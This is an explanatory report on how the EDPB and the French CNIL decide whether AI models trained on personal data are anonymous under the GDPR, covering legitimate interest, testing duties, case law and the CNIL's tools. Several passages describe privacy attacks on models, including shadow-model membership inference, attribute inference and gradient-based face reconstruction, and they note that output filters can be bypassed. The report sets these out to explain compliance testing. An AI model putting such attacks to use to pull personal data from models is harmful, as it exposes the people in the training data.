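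An authority examines how the developer chose its sources, whether it removed or pseudonymised personal data, and whether it used techniques that limit memorisation, above all differential privacy. It then looks for audits and code reviews confirming that the developer built the model as planned. Finally, it considers how much and how well the developer tested the model, and against which attacks. The Board's list of attacks includes membership inference, regurgitation and model inversion. The Board warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. The CNIL's respondents had made the same complaint.

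The developer's documentation should ideally include the threat model (which attackers it considered and what they could do), the ratio of training data to parameters, and reports on who tested the model, when and how. No single item is decisive. But if the authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance under Article 5(2). The authority does not have to extract personal data from the model itself. This puts most of the burden on the developer and is probably the most important practical point in the Opinion.

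### What remains of the Hamburg argument

The Board doesn't mention the Hamburg paper, but it rejects the claim that language models never store personal data and most of the reasoning behind it. Hamburg had argued that neither tokens nor the learned relations between them relate to anybody. The Board replies, in effect, that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and that this is particularly true of model parameters. It also counts inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically as personal data, so the fact that a model generates its output afresh doesn't rule out personal data. And it treats membership inference as relevant to anonymity, whereas Hamburg had dismissed it in a footnote.

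Other parts of Hamburg's argument still hold. The Board agrees that models do not usually contain records that somebody could isolate. The cost and difficulty of an attack still matter, so Hamburg's points about expertise and access to training data can still be used as evidence about a particular model, but they no longer settle the question for all language models.

### Legitimate interest

Training on personal data needs a legal basis, and so does holding a model that contains such data, but consent is rarely practical for data scraped from the web. The Board confirmed that developers and users of models can rely on legitimate interest instead, if they pass a three-step test. In one of the CNIL's examples, a social network with a public forum wants to train a chatbot to answer questions by summarising users' posts.

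1. **The interest must be legitimate.** It has to be lawful, clearly defined and real rather than speculative. The Board names the development of a conversational agent to assist users as an example.
2. **The processing must be necessary.** The training must serve the interest, and no less intrusive method may be available that works just as well. The network would have to ask whether it could use fewer posts, or posts without usernames.
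3. **Users' interests and rights must not override the network's interest.** This depends on the harm that could result, for example if the chatbot repeated an embarrassing post, and on what users could reasonably expect. A line in a privacy policy is not enough to create that expectation. The network can add safeguards to tip the balance, but measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as extra.

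The CNIL completed its own guidance on legitimate interest in June 2025. In the English version, *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), the CNIL considers that the forum chatbot will generally pass the legitimate interest test, because the network uses only posts that people have made freely and manifestly public, leaves out private conversations, lets users opt out in advance and puts a notice on its homepage. The CNIL thinks a developer would be unlikely to pass if it scraped images indiscriminately, took no precautions against memorisation and described its purpose only as "the provision of new services". A coaching platform that wants to train a chatbot on clients' conversations with their coaches needs consent, because the clients expect confidentiality.

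The CNIL is stricter than the Board about scraping. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to list what automated programs may not collect. The Board treats respecting this file as one possible safeguard, while the CNIL considers that a developer who ignores it, or gets around a CAPTCHA, has gone beyond what people can reasonably expect. Some contributors wanted the CNIL to go further, arguing that before ChatGPT nobody could have known that developers would use their posts in this way. The CNIL replied in its *Fiches pratiques IA sur la mobilisation de l’intérêt légitime* (2025) that expectations depend on the circumstances of each case, which does little to address the concerns of somebody who wrote on a forum in 2009.

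In the guidance, the CNIL recommends that developers remove duplicates and outliers, limit overfitting and use fewer parameters relative to the data. If these measures make it impossible to obtain personal data from the model, the model is anonymous. If they only reduce the risk, they still count in the developer's favour in the third step.

### Models trained unlawfully

If a developer trains a model without a valid legal basis, and then uses the model while it retains personal data, the EDPB lets the authority decide how far the original breach affects that use. Where the developer relies on legitimate interest, the breach counts against it in the balancing. The authority can also fine the developer or order it to delete the unlawfully processed data. If deleting only part of the dataset is not possible, the authority can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or even the model,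 provided this is proportionate.

Another company that deploys the model must first make an appropriate check. It should find out where the data came from and whether an authority or a court has found a breach, and it should check more thoroughly if its use of the model creates greater risks for the people in the training data. National law can be stricter. The Board mentions an Italian rule that bars anyone from using data processed in violation of data protection law.

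If, however, the developer made the model anonymous before anyone deployed it, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach does not affect that operation. Processing personal data that users later enter still needs its own legal basis, and the authority can still penalise the developer for the training. Hamburg had wanted this result for every language model, but the Board allows it only if somebody can demonstrate anonymity. A developer whose training may have been unlawful has a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous, and the Board warns authorities not to accept that claim without evidence.

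### Did the CNIL shape the Opinion?

The CNIL took part in the Board's work, but no published document shows that it wrote or proposed any particular passage. The CNIL's vice-president, Anne Debet, explains in its annual report for 2024 that CNIL staff prepare the Board's documents with their counterparts in working groups. She gives the request about AI models as one example of this collaboration that year. The Board does not name a lead author in the Opinion or cite anything by the CNIL or LINC.

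The two texts overlap. LINC had written about membership inference in 2022, and the CNIL's draft criteria of June 2024 included the ratio of parameters to data, which appears in the Board's list of documentation as the ratio of data to parameters. But membership inference is a standard topic in the field, and the Irish authority had raised it in its request. For the ratio, the Board cites academic work, including a 2019 article by Belkin and colleagues. The texts also clearly differ, since the CNIL was considering a list that would excuse some models from analysis, while the Board presumes that models need a thorough analysis.

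The Opinion's influence on the CNIL is better documented. After the consultation, the CNIL revised its criteria for people's reasonable expectations in light of the Opinion, and included a voluntary right to erasure to be consistent with it. It also promised to pass contributors' questions on to the Board for separate guidelines on legitimate interest, so material from the consultation could reach the Board. It is unknown whether any reached it this way before December 2024.

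### The complaint about "case by case"

The main criticism of the Opinion is that it leaves developers unsure how the law applies to them. Jameson and colleagues counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might". They expect national authorities to reach different conclusions, as they already do on anonymisation in general, and suspect that the Board may have been vague on purpose. They also found the CNIL's guidance on legitimate interest more comprehensive.

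The EDPB's reason is that investigating specific models is the job of the national authorities. The Irish questions were broad and covered many types of model, and the technology changes quickly, so the Board offered a framework and did not try to deal with every situation. This is a good reason for not publishing a list of anonymous models, especially as the CNIL's respondents could not agree on a numerical threshold either, but a weaker one for giving no worked example of a model that passes. The Board uses the voice imitator as an example of a model that is not anonymous, but a developer who wants to show that a model is anonymous gets only a list of evidence to collect, none of which is conclusive.

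## The CNIL's test for whether a model is anonymous (July 2025 to now)

On 22 July 2025 the CNIL published guidance that turns the Board's list of evidence into a procedure. The developer documents the training, checks the model for nine warning signs, in most cases tests it with attacks, and then decides whether the likelihood of re-identifying anyone is insignificant. The guidance includes several worked examples, but neither it nor the Opinion gives an example of a model that passes.

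Every developer that trains a model on personal data has to do this analysis, even if it is sure of the answer. A developer that claims its model is anonymous must be able to show the analysis to the CNIL. The file should contain any impact assessment, the data protection officer's advice, the precautions taken for each source of training data, and the attackers considered, from the weakest to the strongest. It can include a theoretical argument, for example that the model is too small to memorise much, but in most cases the CNIL also wants the results of attacks on the finished model.

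### Nine warning signs

The CNIL dropped its 2024 idea of exempting models from the full analysis if they showed no warning signs. The guidance lists nine signs, any of which may be enough to require an attack test, and a model with none of them may still need the test.

| Warning sign | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Identifying or precise data, such as names, faces or exact birth dates | Whatever the model retains points to somebody |
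| Rare or outlying records | With few similar records to learn from, training fits the record itself |
| Exact or near duplicates | Each repetition pushes the weights further towards the same content |
| Many parameters relative to the data | The model has room for individual examples |
| Overfitting | The model treats its training examples differently from new ones, which is what a membership test detects |
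| No differential privacy or similar guarantee | Nothing limits how much one record can change the weights |
| Fine-tuning on personal data | Further training can cause memorisation just as the original training can, often with more sensitive data |
| A generative function | The model produces content resembling its training data, so a copy can appear in ordinary use |
| Published attacks on similar models | Somebody has already shown that extraction works |

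The CNIL suggests a remedy for most of these signs, but some remedies have drawbacks. One of its examples is a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' addresses, medical histories and habits. Some areas have few patients in the data, so those patients are outliers, and an attacker might use the model's scores to learn whether they have cancer. The CNIL considers the presence of such outliers sufficient on its own to require a test. Deleting their records would protect them but would probably make the predictions worse for their areas.

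Differential privacy has the advantage of a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer caps each record's influence on the weights and adds random noise. The number ε (epsilon) measures the strength of the guarantee. In the simplest version, including a given record can make any outcome of training at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without that record. A membership test therefore cannot flag members at more than e^ε times its rate for non-members.

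With ε = 1, that limit is about 2.7. If 1% of the candidates were in the training set, a flag can raise a candidate's chance of having been in it to at most 2.7%. The cautious test described earlier, which flagged members 100 times as often as non-members, would be possible only if ε were at least 4.6. But the guarantee covers one record at a time. If Marie Delorme's phone number appears on forty pages, the combined limit is e^(40ε), which is too high to protect her, so the developer still has to remove duplicates. The CNIL asks for "acceptable levels" of differential privacy but gives no value for ε.

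### A model that cannot regurgitate

Another of the CNIL's examples is a neural network that recognises household appliances from electricity consumption, and so has no text or images to regurgitate. Suppose only three households in the training data own a pottery kiln. Because the network learned to recognise kilns from those three, it may classify their data with much higher confidence than another kiln owner's. An attacker who has a household's consumption data can run that data through the network and infer from the confidence level that the household took part in the data collection.

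The CNIL finds two warning signs, the rare appliance and the large number of parameters, and concludes that the developer must test the network. It does not decide whether the network is anonymous. The harm here looks small, since somebody who already has a family's consumption data knows more about the family than the attack would reveal. The same attack would do much more harm in a case like the Alzheimer's study.

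High confidence alone is weak evidence that a household was in the data, because some households are easy to classify either way. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to try out its testing software, describes how an attacker can get better evidence. The attacker trains several "shadow" models, including some records and leaving others out, and observes how the models respond to each kind. The attacker then trains another program to tell the two kinds of response apart and applies it to the real model.

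The call also describes attribute inference. The attacker knows somebody's age, sex and postcode but not their income, and tries different incomes in the model. The model's confidence is moderate at €20,000 and very high at €80,000, so the attacker guesses €80,000. The CNIL distinguishes this from a general deduction that people in a certain postcode are often rich. A tester has to check which of the two has happened, for instance by comparing the model with one trained without that person's record. If both models are more confident at €80,000, the guess came from the postcode and not from the person's record.

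To invert a face recognition model, an attacker gives it an image of random grey pixels, and the model returns a 0.01% probability that the image shows Mr Dupont. The attacker then works out which pixels to lighten or darken to raise that probability, changes them slightly, and repeats this until a blurred but recognisable face appears.

### Why passing does not prove anonymity

The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and moving on to harder ones. A few very specific prompts may be enough to show that a generative model has memorised something. If they produce nothing, the developer has learned little, since even a different attack of the same type may succeed.

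Testing a random sample can also miss people whose data can be extracted. Suppose a tester picks 1,000 people at random from a million in the training data, tries to extract their phone numbers and gets none. The tester can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the million are exposed to that attack. That could still be almost 3,000 people, and the Board's test requires the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant for every person. It makes more sense to attack the rare and duplicated records first, so that the warning signs used to decide whether a test is necessary also help the tester choose which records to attack.

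Developers can also plant invented records, called canaries, in the training data and later try to extract them from the model. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people can have their data corrected or erased in AI models, describes these audits as the most mature approach for generative models. It also reports that many methods have difficulty identifying memorised data reliably, and that results depend on how the tester designs the canaries and prompts. Canaries measure a model's general tendency to leak, so they are little help in finding out whether it would leak a particular person's data. A company that downloads a finished model can't plant them.

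Like the Board, the CNIL gives no figure for an "insignificant" likelihood.

### The hospital's choice

In the CNIL's longest example, a hospital wants a language model to help write consultation reports. It trains a model on public data to give it general language skills, then fine-tunes it on medical reports that it has pseudonymised by removing or replacing whatever directly identifies the patients. The warning signs mean the model needs testing, so the hospital starts with simple queries, which already extract personal data that came from the public text.

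The model is therefore not anonymous. The hospital still doesn't know how easily somebody could extract the medical reports, and the CNIL lets it choose what to do next.

The hospital can stop testing, but it then has to assume that simple queries are highly likely to extract everything in the training data, including the medical reports. It must therefore protect the model as if anyone able to query it could read patients' files. Alternatively, it can continue with harder attacks and estimate the likelihood of extraction separately for the public text and the medical reports. If the reports turn out to be hard to extract, the hospital can justify lighter safeguards, since most of what can be extracted was already public.

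The pessimistic assumption is a good default, because a developer gains nothing by not testing. But a hospital that does test its model has an incentive to do it badly, since it will have lighter duties if its attacks are too weak to find anything. The CNIL tries to prevent this by requiring anyone who tests to use all the attacks that people are reasonably likely to use, and by judging the tests against the state of the art, but this works only if somebody competent reads the documentation.

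### From model to system

Suppose the hospital now keeps the model on its own server and lets doctors use it only through a text box. The CNIL accepts that the use of such a system may fall outside the GDPR, even though the model does not, if the likelihood of obtaining personal data through the system is insignificant. Users, even malicious ones, must not be able to reach the model file or reconstruct it by reasonable means. The hospital can also restrict who has access, alter the model's outputs, encrypt the model and log its use. The CNIL requires attack tests for all systems that rely on these protections, and in most cases for a model on its own.

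The exemption covers only the training data in the model. If a doctor types a patient's name into the prompt, the GDPR still applies to that name. Whoever holds the model file also still has to comply with the GDPR for the data in it.

The CNIL's approach is almost the reverse of Hamburg's 2024 position, which was that the law covers a system's input and output but not the model itself. Under the CNIL's approach, a person may have rights against the company that holds the weights, even if the chatbot never mentions that person.

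The CNIL's announcement of the guidance presented robust filters as a concrete way to keep a system outside the GDPR. Recital 26 provides a good legal argument for this, because a doctor who can only type into a text box can do much less than someone who has the model file. But Grasshoff and colleagues note that people have found ways around such filters. Filters can also recognise a ten-digit number much more easily than a sentence revealing that somebody's neighbour has depression.

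How well a filter protects a model depends heavily on the number of users. If a filter fails once in 100,000 attempts and fifty doctors make ten attempts each, the chance that any of them gets through is about 0.5%. A public chatbot with the same filter and a million attempts a day would let through about ten of them daily. Filters and access limits can therefore support a claim that a closed tool with few users is anonymous, but they are much less convincing for a public chatbot and do nothing for a model whose weights anyone can download. The CNIL also warns that limited access does not automatically make the likelihood insignificant, and that contracts and legal prohibitions can only supplement technical measures.

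### The Court, the Commission and the Board

Six weeks after the CNIL published the guidance, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a related question in *EDPS v SRB* (4 September 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing names with codes that only the SRB could link to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the shareholders and creditors about Deloitte.

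The Court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The SRB could identify the authors, so its duty to inform them did not depend on whether Deloitte could.

The case was not about AI, but it supports the CNIL's move from assessing the model to assessing the system, since the same information can be personal data for the company that holds a model but not for a customer who can only type prompts into it. It also supports David Rosenthal's argument that whether a model contains personal data depends on who has it. It does little to help developers, who usually have the training data and can run any attack on the model.

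In its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. At present, an assessor also considers the means of identification available to other people. Under the proposed wording, a company that only passes on a model might argue that it need not consider what the next user can extract.

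Another part of the proposal, however, assumes that models can contain personal data. A developer that found sensitive data, such as health data, in a model would have to remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop the model from revealing them. Something like a filter would be enough in the second case.

In February 2026 the Board and the EDPS urged the EU's legislators not to adopt the new definition. According to Dastra, a privacy software company, a separate law from the same package entered into force on 27 July 2026. That law changes the timetable of the EU's AI Act but not the GDPR's definition of personal data, so it does not affect the CNIL's test.

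The Board has also been working on general guidelines on anonymisation, and in December 2025 it consulted stakeholders on what the SRB judgment means for those guidelines. They may not settle much about AI models. The CNIL writes that its own criteria reflect the technical peculiarities of AI and do not automatically apply to anonymisation in other fields. General criteria presumably do not automatically apply to AI models either.

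### When a claim of anonymity fails

A developer may conclude in good faith that its model is anonymous and later learn that someone has extracted personal data from it, either because the developer missed a weakness or because attacks improved. The CNIL therefore recommends repeating the analysis regularly and giving users a way to report incidents.

After an extraction, the developer should prevent further use of the weakness and try to find out who has already used it. It must also consider whether a personal data breach has occurred. If so, it must document the breach, notify the CNIL within 72 hours if people are likely to be at risk, and inform those people if the risk is high. In serious cases, the CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

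The CNIL says that a developer may escape liability for a breach if its original analysis was sufficient and well documented, an unforeseeable advance made the extraction possible, and the developer then reacted properly. However, developers may find it hard to prove that an advance was unforeseeable, since the original analysis already had to consider extraction techniques in development.

Individuals have less power to demand retraining. Grasshoff and colleagues quote separate CNIL guidance that in principle lets a developer refuse an erasure request if retraining would be very expensive. They also warn that a passage accepting that developers generally cannot identify a particular person within a model could be a dangerous loophole if authorities read it broadly. A developer could then hold a model that is not anonymous and still reject most requests about it.

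### The missing guidance and the tools

It is still unclear what else the holder of such a model must do. In July 2025 the CNIL promised recommendations on this for the second half of that year, after a public consultation. The English version of its guidance, dated January 2026, still refers to them as a future sheet. Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* lists the subject among the CNIL's plans for 2026. The CNIL's English-language AI news from May to early December 2026 does not include the recommendations, so they have probably not been published. A company that downloads an open model therefore has guidance on how to test whether the GDPR applies, but much less on what to do if it does.

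The CNIL has made more visible progress on tools. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month project to build a software library for testing whether a model leaks its training data. PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on digital platforms, is mainly responsible for writing it. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributes its knowledge of attacks, and a research programme led by the computer science institute Inria provides scientific direction. Researchers have published many attacks, but mostly as experimental code that a small company would struggle to use.

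In early 2026 the partners invited companies, laboratories and public bodies to try the library without pay, starting with a workshop on 13 April. Since a test may extract real people's data, it can itself be processing under the GDPR. The CNIL treats the project's tests as scientific research, provided that participants use lawfully obtained models and data, work in a secure environment and do not use the results to make decisions about individuals. The partners planned to publish the library in autumn 2026. The CNIL has not mentioned a release or any results in its English news.

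The second tool, Genmod, which the CNIL released in November 2025, uses public information from the model-sharing site Hugging Face to show a model's ancestors and descendants. Anyone can download an open model, modify it and publish the result, which may still contain personal data that the original memorised. *Open source AI project* (Berkouk and Charles, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on personal data, a second model derived from it and a third derived from the second, all of which may contain the data. According to the CNIL, the August 2026 version of Genmod updates its data weekly and can search a whole family tree in about twenty seconds.

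Genmod would be useful after a model's claim to anonymity fails, because withdrawing the model does not remove the models derived from it. But Genmod shows only where a model came from, not whether it still contains personal data, and it can't trace private copies that aren't on Hugging Face.

The CNIL's guidance, the PANAME documents and the material on Genmod do not give the outcome of the CNIL's full test for any named model. *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte*, the CNIL's notice accompanying Genmod, gives an example of regurgitation in which the image generator Stable Diffusion, given a caption about the actress Emma Watson, produced a near copy of a photograph from its training data. This is strong evidence of memorisation, but the CNIL does not say whether Stable Diffusion is subject to the GDPR. Hamburg's review of LLMoin examined a named product,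 but it assessed the system's safeguards and did not apply the CNIL's procedure to the underlying model.
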